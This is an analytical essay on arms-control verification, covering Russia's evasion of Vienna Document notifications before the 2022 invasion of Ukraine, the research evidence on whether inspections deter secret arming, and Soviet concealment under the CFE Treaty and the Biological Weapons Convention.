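In January 2022 Russia and Belarus announced a joint exercise in Belarus called Allied Resolve. Moscow said troop numbers would stay within the Vienna Document's thresholds, while NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, expected about 30,000 Russian troops in the country. Latvia asked to inspect Russian activity to find out whether Russia should have given notice of it. Russia refused, then announced that it would host no more inspections or evaluation visits, citing Covid-19 both times.

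Russia had some grounds for citing Covid-19, since many states had stopped hosting visitors since 2020 and the Vienna Document allows a state to turn inspectors away in circumstances beyond its control. But Russia had admitted the Swiss team in 2021, during the pandemic, and the Latvian defence ministry pointed out that Covid-19 had not stopped Russia from moving troops on a massive scale. Russia had similarly cited *force majeure* under Open Skies to refuse flights over large exercises.

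In February Ukraine again invoked the procedure for unusual military activity, and Russia did not take part. At the meeting of OSCE states on 18 February, the American ambassador, Michael Carpenter, said Russia probably had between 169,000 and 190,000 personnel in and near Ukraine, up from about 100,000 at the end of January. Allied Resolve was due to end on 20 February, but that day the Belarusian defence minister said the Russian troops would stay. Russia invaded on 24 February, partly from Belarus.

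Russia had by then broken the notification rules on a large scale. The US State Department (2023) counted almost 60 battalion tactical groups, the basic Russian combat formations of the time, in three roughly equal concentrations of about 20 in Belarus, in Crimea and near Belgorod. A concentration that size would have stayed below the notification threshold of 9,000 troops only if its groups averaged fewer than 450 soldiers and had no supporting troops. A group normally had about 600 to 900 soldiers. The State Department therefore concluded that all three concentrations almost certainly required notification, and that Russia gave notice of none of them.

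It also concluded that Russia should have invited observers to the concentration near Belgorod. It did not conclude this about the other two, in Belarus and Crimea, because the host state must invite observers and Russia was not the lawful host in either place. A state that gathers its army in an ally's country therefore leaves the ally responsible for inviting observers.

### Everyone saw the troops

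Before the invasion, Russia concealed very little about how many troops it had or where they were. Satellites had photographed the camps, newspapers had printed the pictures, and American officials had announced running totals. Russia therefore gained little of the hidden military advantage that a secret mobilisation would have brought. The State Department wrote that Russia's "calculated lack of transparency" had helped make the invasion possible, but this is hard to accept as a claim about the size of the force.

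Governments disagreed about the purpose of the force. The same tanks can take part in an exercise, put pressure on a government during negotiations or start a war. Russia denied that it meant to invade. A bluff to extract concessions was a sensible guess, because Russia had just made sweeping demands and its build-up the previous spring had ended without an attack. In late January Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, was still complaining that foreign talk of imminent war was causing panic. Intelligence about Russian plans convinced Washington that Russia meant to invade, but Washington could share only part of it. A yearly table of units and weapons could not have supplied that intelligence.

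Russia submitted the figures required by the yearly exchange on 15 December 2021, ten weeks before the invasion, when its forces were already gathering. The figures cover a unit's organisation and normal base, so they can be accurate even while the unit is camped 500 kilometres away. A government preparing an attack could therefore comply with the exchange with almost no harm to its plans, and it had to evade only the rules on current activity.

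Inspections might have revealed somewhat more about Russia's purpose. Inspectors can see whether units have brought field hospitals and live ammunition in quantities that an ordinary exercise does not need. This may be why Russia stopped the visits when it did. But four inspectors with 48 hours would have seen only a small part of a force spread over three countries, and Russia could have described whatever they found as realistic training.

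The refusal suggested that Russia had something to hide, since a state with a harmless exercise could easily have calmed its neighbours by letting the Latvians in. But it was not conclusive, because Iraq had obstructed inspectors when it had no weapons left to hide, and the Americans had wrongly concluded that it still had some.

Being watched did not deter Russia either, apparently because it did not fear the response enough. President Joe Biden had said in December that he was not considering sending American troops unilaterally to defend Ukraine. The threatened response was mainly sanctions and weapons for the Ukrainian army, and Vladimir Putin evidently thought Russia could bear both or would win before they took effect. He might have invaded even if Russia had answered every question in Vienna.

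Rosa-Hernández argues that the document by design did little to prevent the invasion, but made it easier for Ukraine and NATO countries to call out the build-up publicly. Ukraine could ask its question under a rule Russia had accepted, and every government in Europe could see that Russia didn't answer. This probably helped Ukraine's diplomacy, but it is a smaller benefit than preventing an attack, which was the original aim.

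### Russia stops sending figures

Konstantin Gavrilov, the head of Russia's arms control delegation in Vienna, announced the end of Russia's yearly reports in a letter. Accounts differ on when he sent it. *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange* (Rosa Hernández, 2023), which first reported the letter, dates it to 16 January 2022, and Hernández repeats that date in a follow-up article a month later. *Russia refuses to disclose information about its armed forces to OSCE* (European Pravda, 2023) gives 16 January 2023.

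The later year, 2023, is correct. Gavrilov was refusing to supply figures for 2023, which were not due until December 2022. One reason he gave was that the Czech Republic had suspended its commitments towards Russia, which happened only in July 2022, according to a Russian diplomat's interview published by the state news agency TASS. He also addressed the letter to the ambassador of Bosnia and Herzegovina as chair of the OSCE's Forum for Security Co-operation, and that country opened its chairmanship on 18 January 2023, according to the OSCE. Russia had therefore been at war for almost eleven months when it stopped sending figures, whereas a letter from January 2022 would have looked like part of the preparations for the invasion.

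Gavrilov's other main reason was Ukraine's statement in November 2022 that it would not take part in the exchange for 2023. He assumed that any figures Russia supplied would "for sure end up in the hands of" the Czechs and Ukrainians. He also accused 29 states, including the United States, Britain and Germany, of sending certain notifications late. He wrote that Bulgaria, France and Poland had not invited Russians to visit their bases, and that the Netherlands had dropped Russia from its list of recipients. The State Department replied that the United States was still meeting all its commitments, including those to Russia.

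In the TASS interview, the Russian diplomat Nikolay Kobrinets said that the exchange had become an extra source of intelligence, which Western countries used to help Ukraine's armed forces. Shoigu had said in August 2022 that without trust the verification mechanism "actually becomes a source of intelligence information".

This is a very clear example of the trade-off between transparency and security. Russia's argument has some force, because a list of units with their bases and major weapons helps an enemy choose targets. Ukraine was entitled to the list, and if Russia had withheld it, a friendly government could have given Ukraine a copy. Russia had raised the same worry about Open Skies images reaching the United States.

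Disclosure would probably have harmed Russia less than Kobrinets implied. The figures give authorised peacetime strengths rather than the number of soldiers present, so they would not directly have shown how many men Russia had lost. Ukraine and its allies were already following Russian units closely by other means. Information about new formations and changes in equipment would have revealed more, and Rosa-Hernández suspects that Russia was partly hiding weakness in its conventional forces. If so, Russia had a similar motive to the British Admiralty, which in 1932 did not want other countries to learn how low its stocks had fallen.

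The complaint about reciprocity is weaker. Russia had started the war that made it dangerous to share the figures, and Ukraine had at least as good a reason to keep its own from an invader. An official from an OSCE state told Rosa Hernández that 50 states had supplied their figures by February 2023, and that Armenia, Mongolia, Poland and Ukraine were late. Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan had sent nothing for years, so Russia was the only state that had newly dropped out, and it withheld its figures even from governments that were still sending it theirs.

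Gavrilov had a better case when he complained that Russia had learned from the press about Orion 23, a large multinational exercise in France. But in the remarks Rosa-Hernández quotes, he does not claim that the exercise crossed a notification threshold, and Russia had spent years insisting that other states had no right to be told about exercises below the thresholds.

### Still in force, without Russian figures

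Russia never renounced the Vienna Document. Kobrinets said Russia's next steps would depend on how other states applied it. On 15 January 2024 Russia sent another letter, refusing to supply figures for that year because several states had suspended their commitments towards it. During 2024 it also sent no report on its defence planning and no calendar of exercises. The State Department says Russia still sent only a quarterly summary of its notifications, which contained nothing new. Russia then missed the deadline for the 2025 figures, the third yearly exchange in a row that it had missed.

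In May 2023, Russia also gave nine days' notice that it was ending a separate agreement with Finland. The agreement, made in 2000, allowed each country one evaluation visit a year to the other beyond the Vienna Document's quotas. In practice, it had already stopped being equal before the war. *Russia terminates bilateral agreement between Finland and Russia on military evaluation visits*, from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, shows that Russian officers visited a Finnish air command in both 2020 and 2021, while the Finns made no visits to Russia in those years because of Covid-19 restrictions.

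Western governments have had to decide whether to keep sending figures to Russia, which sends none back. If they stop, they damage an arrangement that still works among more than 50 countries. If they exclude only Russia, as the Czechs did, Belarus can pass the figures on to Moscow. Gavrilov feared the same kind of leak in the opposite direction. Rosa-Hernández notes that Belarus said in mid-2022 that it would resume verification visits, so Moscow has a cooperative partner inside the system whatever it does itself.

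Russia announced a Zapad exercise for 2023 but did not hold it, and the next one took place in September 2025. Belarus first planned for about 13,000 troops on its territory, which would have reached the threshold for observers. In May 2025 it said it would halve that number and move the main manoeuvres away from its western border. It eventually put the total at about 7,000, including some 1,000 Russians. Officers from more than 20 countries came to watch, including two Americans, whom the Belarusian defence minister told to look at whatever interested them.

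Most of the exercise took place outside Belarus, where the invited officers had been watching. On 16 September Putin visited a training ground in the Nizhny Novgorod region, east of Moscow, and said that 100,000 troops were taking part at 41 sites. Belarus had declared about 7% of that number for the part it hosted.

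## Is there evidence that mandatory visibility reduced secret arming?

The disclosure rules probably influenced how Russia and Belarus described the Zapad 2017 exercise, but it doesn't follow that the two countries trained fewer soldiers or bought fewer weapons. Some evidence does suggest that mandatory visibility has restrained secret arming, and the best of it concerns nuclear weapons. But nobody has separated the effect of visibility from that of everything that came with it, such as limits on weapons, better relations and the threat of sanctions.

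### Why the effect is hard to measure

Researchers can count only the secret programmes that someone has discovered. Inspections should discourage some governments from starting a programme, but they should also expose a larger share of the rest. Suppose ten of 100 states arm secretly without inspections, and three are caught. With inspections, only five arm secretly, but four are caught. Secret arming has halved, but known cases have risen. Known cases could also fall without any drop in secret arming, if inspections merely teach governments to hide their programmes better.

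States also choose whether to accept inspections. A government that doesn't want a weapon loses little by promising not to build it and letting others check, so its compliance is not evidence that inspections deterred it. If Coe and Vaynman are right about when states accept inspections, existing agreements are the ones most likely to work, so their record is weak evidence of what inspections could do elsewhere.

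The new rules took effect in Europe just as the Cold War was ending. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991 and the Soviet Union that December. Armies and exercises would have shrunk in those years even without the Stockholm and Vienna documents.

*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research institute, describes the ideal experiment as running history twice, once with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and once without it. The next best test would use a group of states that came under inspection at random. Researchers would also need a measure of secret arming that did not depend on the inspectors, such as archives opened after a change of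 regime, and they would have to check whether states had shifted their arming to places or weapons the rule did not cover.

No fair test exists of whether mandatory visibility reduced secret arming. The states that volunteer for inspections tend to be those already willing to be open about their forces. Victors have sometimes avoided this problem by imposing inspections, as on Germany after the First World War and Iraq after 1991. But they imposed them on the states they most suspected of wanting to rearm, so a comparison with other states would make inspections look less effective than they were.

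### What the case studies found

Lindley (2006), in *Promoting Peace with Information*, asked whether international institutions give rivals more information about each other, and whether this helps keep the peace. He studied four United Nations peacekeeping missions and the first five crises of the Concert of Europe, the forum that the great powers formed in Vienna in 1814–15. For each hypothesis, he worked out what evidence he should find if it were true, then looked for that evidence by tracing events through documents and interviews.

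One hypothesis was that openness reduces cheating. The table gives his ratings for the four missions, on this question and two related ones.

| UN mission | Added to what the parties knew | Reduced unwarranted fears | Reduced cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyprus | Moderate to weak | Moderate to weak | Moderate to weak |
| Golan Heights | Moderate to weak | Moderate to weak | Weak |
| Namibia | Moderate to strong | Moderate to strong | Moderate |
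| Cambodia | Moderate | Moderate to strong | Weak, or failure |

In Namibia and Cambodia, openness did more to calm fears than to stop cheating. Before the Cambodian election of 1993, some voters believed that the pencils in the polling booths contained radio beacons that would reveal how they had voted. The UN's radio station, the most popular in the country, persuaded people that the ballot was secret, and 90% of eligible voters took part.

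The same mission was much less successful at supervising the government in Phnom Penh, which had good reasons to avoid supervision. According to Lindley, officials used wireless phones to get around the monitors and moved work to agencies that the UN did not supervise. Many decisions left no written record, because power often lay with army officers, provincial governors and officials' relatives. When the UN identified people who had abused human rights, it could not arrest them and mostly had to rely on the same government to punish them, so little happened.

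On the Golan Heights, Israel and Syria already watched each other closely, so UN inspectors could add little, and some areas were off limits to them. In Cyprus, each side was so suspicious of the other that a reassuring UN report might not change anyone's mind. But the peacekeepers there often used what they learned to make troublemakers back down before an incident grew. Lindley concludes that openness works best where other information is scarce and people are somewhat mistaken about each other, but not so hostile that they ignore new facts. He also thinks detailed rules help, because it is hard to accuse anyone of cheating without them.

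These ratings are one scholar's judgement, and they don't always match his text. He rates the Golan mission moderate to weak at reducing fears but writes elsewhere that there were no fears for it to reduce. Cheating in these cases meant things like fortifying a buffer zone or intimidating voters, which are easier to see than a weapons laboratory. The study is fair evidence that monitoring can discourage visible breaches of a local agreement, but it provides little evidence about secret arming.

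In an appendix on arms control, Lindley found it very hard to document any case in which an Open Skies flight had changed a government's assessment of a threat. The one clear success he found was a separate agreement between Hungary and Romania. In March 1990 almost 20,000 ethnic Romanians and Hungarians fought each other in the Transylvanian town of Târgu Mureș. Romania proposed mutual overflights that July. Negotiations began the following February, and the two governments settled the main points in three days. Their treaty of May 1991 allowed each country four flights a year of up to eight hours each, with a week's notice.

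The Hungarian negotiator, Márton Krasznai, later claimed that the treaty had an "enormous" effect. An American official who helped to run Open Skies agreed that the flights had been calming. Neither was impartial, though the speed of the talks suggests that both governments wanted to be observed. Lindley suspects that four flights a year provided the appearance of openness as much as actual openness. Hungary and Romania were also trying to convince foreign investors that the region was stable, which gave them a reason for restraint apart from the flights. Nothing in the case suggests that either country was arming in secret.

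Openness can also make a crisis worse. *The Surprising Logic of Transparency* (1999), by the political scientists Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord, examines seven crises, from the one that led to the War of 1812 to the Sino-Soviet border dispute of 1969. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Too Much Information*, neither side wanted war in any of them, but four led to war. Finel and Lord argue that the press in an open society pays more attention to threats than to quiet offers of compromise, so a foreign government may miss the offers.

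Seven crises are too few to show how often this happens. Finel and Lord were also writing mainly about the openness of a country's politics and press. An inspector's confidential count of tanks is different because newspapers can't pick the most alarming quotation from it. Finel and Lord's warning applies better to disclosures that quickly become public.

Lindley found a more mixed pattern in the Concert of Europe. In January 1815 Austria, Britain and France signed a secret alliance against Russia and Prussia, which were trying to take Poland and Saxony. The British foreign secretary revealed the alliance to the tsar the next day, and Russia and Prussia backed down. The disclosure worked as a threat and did not calm anyone's fears. Lindley also describes how Henry Kissinger, while mediating between Syria and Israel, filtered and slowed the information passing between them, which almost certainly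 helped to prevent deadlock. Lindley still concludes that openness was moderately helpful in a number of cases and rarely harmful.

### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The strongest statistical evidence comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and must admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. The record is impressive, but most members may never have wanted nuclear weapons.

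Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They treated each country in each year as a separate observation and estimated how likely a country in that position was to have joined the treaty. They then matched members with non-members that were similar on this and other measures. For example, a member with a dangerous rival should be compared with a non-member that also has one.

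In the matched sample, the estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for states outside the treaty and 1.14% for members. Of the 13 earlier quantitative studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six linked the treaty to less proliferation, while seven had mixed results or found no significant relationship.

Matching can only account for things researchers can observe, and they cannot observe whether a government privately wants a bomb. CSIS explains the difficulty by dividing the treaty's members into types. Some never wanted nuclear weapons and joined gladly. Others wanted them but joined under pressure, then found that inspections and the threat of sanctions made a programme too risky. In a third group, a more ambitious government later regretted its predecessor's decision to join but could not expel the inspectors without revealing its plans. The treaty restrained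 only the second and third groups, but all three look alike in the data because every government has an incentive to present itself as never having wanted the bomb.

Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge that their model measures these preferences imperfectly. They calculated that a hidden difference between members and non-members would have to be quite strong to reverse their finding. CSIS calls their study the most credible statistical answer so far but thinks statistical methods may never settle the question. Few countries have ever sought nuclear weapons, and historians disagree about when some programmes began and ended, so reclassifying a few cases could change the results.

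The data also leave out programmes that nobody discovered. Members have more reason than non-members to hide a nuclear weapons programme, because it would break their promise under the treaty. This could make the treaty look more effective than it is, although inspections may offset the error by exposing more of what members do.

Even if the treaty caused the whole difference, the study would not show how much of it was due to visibility, because members accept a legal promise, an international norm, inspections, help with civilian nuclear power and the threat of punishment all at once. It seems unlikely that the promise would have had such an effect if nobody had checked it, but the study does not show this.

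Nobody has produced a comparable result for CSBMs. Jane Vaynman has catalogued about 225 arms control agreements concluded since 1713, but her recent book addresses a different question. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, the book explains when rivals reach agreements and why some agreements require intrusive verification while others require very little. Part of her answer is political uncertainty inside a country, such as from a change of leader or social unrest.

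If she is right, a simple comparison of strictly and loosely monitored agreements would be misleading. States may insist on inspectors when they are least sure what a rival will do. Cheating could then be as common under inspected agreements as under the others, even if inspections deterred a good deal of it.

### Exercises after Stockholm

The Stockholm rules took effect in January 1987, and that August American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk. It was the first inspection under the rules, and the Soviet Union had refused foreign inspectors for decades. Before the rules, foreign officers watched exercises only when the host invited them.

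American satellites could already detect a Soviet division leaving its barracks. The notifications added the purpose and dates of an exercise weeks in advance, so other governments could compare the division's actions with the stated plan. If a force that was not on any calendar appeared, or if one stayed after its exercise was due to end, they would know something was wrong. Governments without satellites gained much more from the notifications. Inspectors on the ground could also see how well equipped and organised the troops were.

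Large exercises became rarer in the following years, but this may have been because Gorbachev was cutting the army and both alliances wanted to save money. No one is known to have abandoned a plan for a surprise attack because of the Stockholm rules. The first inspections are good evidence that intrusive visibility was possible between the two blocs, but they provide little evidence about secret arming because the rules covered exercises, not weapons purchases.

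### Tanks and guns under the CFE Treaty

The CFE Treaty limited each alliance to 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. Its members had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons by the end of the reduction period in November 1995, and they carried out thousands of inspections over the years.

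The limits required these reductions, but visibility made them believable. Satellites can count tanks parked in the open but not those in sheds, and if a row of tanks disappears, it may not be clear whether they were destroyed or moved. Under the treaty, each member declared what it held and where, inspectors checked the declared sites, and other members could watch the weapons being destroyed.

Before the Soviet Union signed the treaty in November 1990, it moved tens of thousands of tanks, guns and armoured vehicles east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply and it could keep them. The move was not secret. It reduced the danger of a sudden attack on Western Europe because the weapons were farther away, but they still existed.

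Russia's later behaviour is weak evidence that visibility discouraged secret cheating. In the mid-1990s, during its first war in Chechnya, Russia wanted more heavy weapons in the Caucasus than the treaty allowed. It demanded a change in the limits, openly exceeded them, and obtained looser ones in 1996. Russia may have acted openly because inspections made hiding the weapons unlikely to work. But an army fighting a war would have been difficult to hide even without inspections, and Russia could reasonably expect Western governments to give way.

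No one has uncovered a large secret tank force in the treaty area from those years. This is consistent with inspections deterring cheating, but also with bankrupt governments having no use for more tanks. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved a year before the treaty took effect in 1992, and some of its former members soon hoped to join NATO.

### New START with and without inspectors

New START is the best case for judging what inspectors add to satellite monitoring. The treaty took effect in February 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each. Satellites can count missile silos, submarines and bombers, but they cannot see how many warheads a missile carries.

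The two governments exchanged figures on their forces every six months, listing missiles and bombers by individual identification numbers. They notified each other when a weapon moved or changed status. Each could make 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the inspectors learned how many warheads each missile was supposed to carry, then chose one missile to check. The host could cover the warheads so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their design. By early 2023 the two sides had made 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications, according to the US State Department.

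A rough calculation shows how much cheating such spot checks could detect. If Russia had secretly put an extra warhead on one in 20 of its roughly 500 deployed missiles, American inspectors checking ten missiles a year at random would have had a 40% chance of finding at least one violation in the first year and a 79% chance within three years. If one missile in five had carried an extra warhead, the chance in the first year would have been 89%. In practice, some inspections went to bomber bases, and a host might have removed the extra warhead before inspectors saw the missile. But the checks made a large violation risky, and a small one would hardly have changed the balance between two such arsenals.

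Russia consistently complied while the inspections were running, but it may have had little temptation to cheat. In the first data exchange, in February 2011, it declared 1,537 deployed warheads, which was already below the limit it did not have to meet until 2018. The inspections gave Washington good reason to believe the Russian figures, but they may not have changed how many warheads Russia deployed.

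Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In August 2022 Russia turned back an American team. In September it declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit, and American inspectors could not check the figure. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023, and Russia missed the March deadline for its next set of figures. The Washington Times (2023) reports that on 1 June the United States stopped sending Russia its own figures and most of its notifications. The United States also revoked Russian inspectors' visas and withheld data from missile tests, but kept announcing its launches of long-range missiles. The State Department described these steps as reversible and meant to bring Russia back into compliance.

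The first effect of losing visibility was uncertainty. The State Department had already warned in a report that Russia might have exceeded the limit of 1,550 warheads. For both 2023 and 2024, the department judged that Russia was probably close to the limit and might have gone slightly over it for part of the year, but that there had been no large breach. American intelligence could evidently rule out a large breach without inspectors, but it could no longer tell whether Russia was just above or just below the limit.

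Independent estimates changed little at first. The Federation of American Scientists put Russia's deployed strategic warheads at about 1,700 in each year from 2023 to 2025, and America's at slightly fewer. Russia could have had 1,700 by this count without breaking the treaty, because New START counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry, while the estimates include the weapons stored at bomber bases. The steady estimates are weak evidence that nothing had changed, because outside experts based them partly on the last treaty figures and on assumptions about how many warheads each type of missile carries. If Russia had quietly added a warhead to some of its missiles, the estimates might have stayed the same.

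New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025 Putin had offered to respect its main limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the offer did not include inspections or data exchanges. The expiry makes it harder to learn what visibility had achieved. While Russia's participation was suspended, the limits still applied but there were no inspections, so a secret increase would have suggested that inspections mattered. Since February 2026 there have been no limits either, so if the arsenals grow, the cause could be the loss of limits or the loss of inspections.

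### Would the honest states have complied anyway?

Trachtenberg (2025) recalls in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that the strategist Colin Gray often said arms control works best when it is needed least. Friendly states can easily agree on limits but don't need them, while hostile states need limits but won't accept or keep them. By this argument, inspections reassure everyone about governments that never meant to cheat, while those that do mean to cheat stay out or evade the inspectors. Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, thinks that Russia and China want to overturn the existing international order and that greater openness about weapons will not change their aims.

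The history of reductions offers Lindley some support. In 2002 the United States and Russia agreed to cut their deployed nuclear warheads sharply, in a treaty with no verification provisions. He takes this as remarkable evidence that such agreements are symptoms of good relations as much as causes of them. But inspectors kept working in both countries under an older treaty, START I, until December 2009, so the two governments were not relying on trust alone.

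Trachtenberg's main historical example is weaker. He points out that the greatest build-up of large Soviet missiles able to strike American nuclear forces came after the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. That treaty limited defences against missiles and did not provide for inspectors. The build-up may show that American hopes for Soviet restraint were naive, but it doesn't show that inspections fail to deter.

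Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, reply that states have reached agreements in bad times as well as good. Their main example is the INF Treaty of 1987, which the superpowers negotiated while tensions were serious and earlier Soviet violations remained unresolved. They argue that rivals need only believe the other side sees some benefit in a deal. The example is less clear-cut than they suggest, because the talks succeeded only once Gorbachev was changing Soviet policy. Still, Washington did not trust Moscow in 1987, which is why it insisted on inspections.

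In *No Losers*, Perkovich accepts part of the critics' point but argues that arms restraint can also create or reinforce better relations. If so, researchers who control for good relations may be removing part of what inspections achieved. He also suggests that cheating may be less risky for governments that face no opposition parties, independent organisations or free press. Inspectors should then matter most in closed countries, where nobody else is likely to expose a violation.

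Russia's record under the INF Treaty and New START allows a rough comparison. INF inspections ended on schedule in 2001, and Russia later developed a missile that the treaty banned. During some of the same years, it complied with New START, which still had active inspections. This is what one would expect if inspections deter cheating, and since the same government was involved in both cases, a general willingness to cheat cannot explain the difference. But Russia's motives might explain it, since Russia wanted the banned missile and had little need for more warheads than New START allowed. INF inspections might also have missed the missile even if they had continued, because they covered only particular sites.

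The sceptics' argument is strongest if governments divide into those that will cheat and those that won't. CSIS's third group does not fit that division. A new leader who wants a bomb may inherit inspectors whom a predecessor admitted, and must then either work under inspection or expel them. North Korea expelled its inspectors in December 2002 and left the NPT the following month. Other governments therefore knew almost at once that it was free to resume making plutonium, but they did not stop it from testing a nuclear weapon in 2006.

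## How did states hide weapons programmes under agreements that required disclosure?

The Soviet Union and later Russia kept weapons outside the controls of the CFE Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the INF Treaty while remaining parties to them. North Korea, by contrast, left the NPT openly. The three cases all involve Moscow, partly because defectors, the Soviet collapse and American intelligence exposed them.

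### Tanks beyond the Urals and tanks in the navy

The CFE Treaty required its members to declare, unit by unit, the weapons it limited between the Atlantic and the Urals. Delegates exchanged the figures in Vienna on 18 November 1990, the day before the treaty was signed. A history reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists describes officers going from table to table to collect each other's data books. Within days they were questioning the Soviet figures. The Soviet Union had reported 41,580 tanks in the area for July 1988 but now declared 20,694.

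Most of the missing weapons had gone east of the Urals, where the treaty did not apply. By Moscow's own count, given in a US Senate report reproduced by FAS, it had moved about 57,300 items: 16,400 tanks, 15,900 armoured vehicles and 25,000 pieces of artillery. This was legal because nobody had yet signed the treaty. It was also done partly for legitimate reasons, since Gorbachev had promised cuts in 1988 and Soviet troops were leaving Eastern Europe. But the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991) concludes that the Soviet defence establishment also wanted to avoid having to destroy the weapons. American officials had once predicted that the treaty would eliminate some 100,000 Soviet items, but it ended up requiring the destruction of about 23,000.

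The chief of the Soviet General Staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, described much of the transfer of weapons to Asia at a Pentagon press conference in early October, and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze sent Washington the numbers on 13 October. A week before the signing, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the Soviet Union had moved tens of thousands of weapons there.

The Soviet Union also had to accept fewer inspections, which was less expected. The treaty set the number of inspections a state had to accept as a percentage of the units and sites where it kept listed weapons. In early October a Soviet negotiator had told his colleagues to expect about 1,600 such units and sites, but the November figures showed fewer than 1,000. In the treaty's opening phase, when the rate was 20%, this meant roughly 180 inspections instead of 320.

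Moscow also left some weapons where they were and changed which service owned them. It transferred three army divisions to the navy and argued that the treaty did not cover naval forces. It made similar claims for vehicles that guarded nuclear missiles and for a few that belonged to civil defence. These were the disputed weapons:

| Soviet force | Tanks | Armoured vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
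| Coastal defence | 813 | 972 | 846 |
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | 0 | 1,701 | 0 |
| Civil defence | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Total | 933 | 3,444 | 1,080 |

The Soviet argument was weak. The treaty counted every listed weapon based on land in the area, apart from named exceptions, and none of those covered naval units. All 21 other signatories, including Moscow's Warsaw Pact allies, rejected the Soviet reading. When the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, refused to reconsider, the American negotiator James Woolsey told him that Washington would accept the Soviet position "over my dead body!" In February, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the White House would not send the treaty to Congress until the Soviet Union complied.

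Gorbachev sent Moiseyev to Washington in May with orders "not to come home without this problem being resolved", according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security*. The two sides settled on 14 June 1991, almost seven months after the signing. FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements by the Governments*, an American legal commentary, sets out the terms:

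- The Soviet Union could keep the weapons in its naval units but had to give up an equal number elsewhere, 3,738 in all, on top of its existing obligations.
- It had to eliminate half of the tanks and artillery inside the treaty area. Half of 933 tanks is 466.5, and the Soviet negotiators, who thought it absurd to destroy half a tank, agreed to 467.
- Other members could request inspections of the naval units, though Moscow could refuse in exceptional cases.
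- From then on, all listed weapons on land in the area counted, whichever service held them, unless the treaty or the settlement expressly said otherwise.

Moscow kept the 1,701 vehicles of its rocket forces outside the limits without having to admit that its interpretation was wrong. It also made a political promise to destroy 14,500 of the weapons beyond the Urals by the end of 1995, and not to store the rest in sets that could quickly equip a division. Russia missed that deadline. Its representative told the other members that the weapons were no threat because weather and neglect had ruined them, and in 1996 the members accepted a new deadline of 2000.

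American officials also suspected that the Soviet figures were false, and at first thought that 20,000 to 40,000 items were unaccounted for. By January 1991 they had reduced this to 2,000 or 3,000, after new intelligence supported the numbers in Shevardnadze's letter. That summer Woolsey told the Senate that the United States had reasonably good evidence of only about 800 undeclared ground weapons, plus a similar number of mostly old aircraft. Perhaps 3,000 more items were on their way east on the day of the signing. The acting CIA director, Richard Kerr, thought that Moscow had declared what it intended to have in the area once the treaty took effect, which would make the figures inaccurate but would not mean that it planned to hide an army. The Senate committee's example of a large violation was 20,000 items, enough for some 25 divisions.

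### Biopreparat

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since March 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but gives its members no right to inspect each other. A government that suspected a violation could ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1986 the members agreed to exchange yearly declarations, starting in 1987, on subjects such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. These were political commitments and in practice voluntary. Many governments sent nothing, and no organisation checked the declarations that others sent.

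The Soviet Union was meanwhile running an enormous biological weapons programme. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts five military sites and nearly 50 other institutes and factories, which worked under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, the ministries of health and agriculture, and Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation. The cover was effective because vaccine research needs many of the same germs and much of the same equipment as weapons research, so a government could truthfully declare that a laboratory existed without disclosing its purpose.

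Other countries had seen signs of the programme. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 64 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory but could not visit the city to find out. Some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible.

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's four main research institutes, exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme. In October 1989, during a trip to France, he asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris. George H. W. Bush and Margaret Thatcher confronted Gorbachev, who denied that the programme existed. CISSM (2019), a research centre at the University of Maryland, considers Pasechnik more important to the exposure than all of Gorbachev's arms control treaties or the collapse of the Soviet Union.

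In January 1991 American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts had prepared for the visit and hid some things, but the experts knew from Pasechnik what to look for and left convinced that the work was meant for weapons. A year later Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, conceded only "a lag in implementing" the convention, though the violations had gone on for nearly 17 years. He was more candid later in 1992. That autumn Biopreparat's deputy director, Ken Alibek, also defected and gave Western governments a much fuller account of the programme.

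In September 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to visit each other's sites, beginning with non-military ones. They made several visits in 1993 and 1994, but could not agree on terms for the military laboratories, and the process stopped. Members of the convention had by then agreed to declare past weapons programmes. Russia's 1992 declaration admitted to offensive work, though Western governments considered it incomplete.

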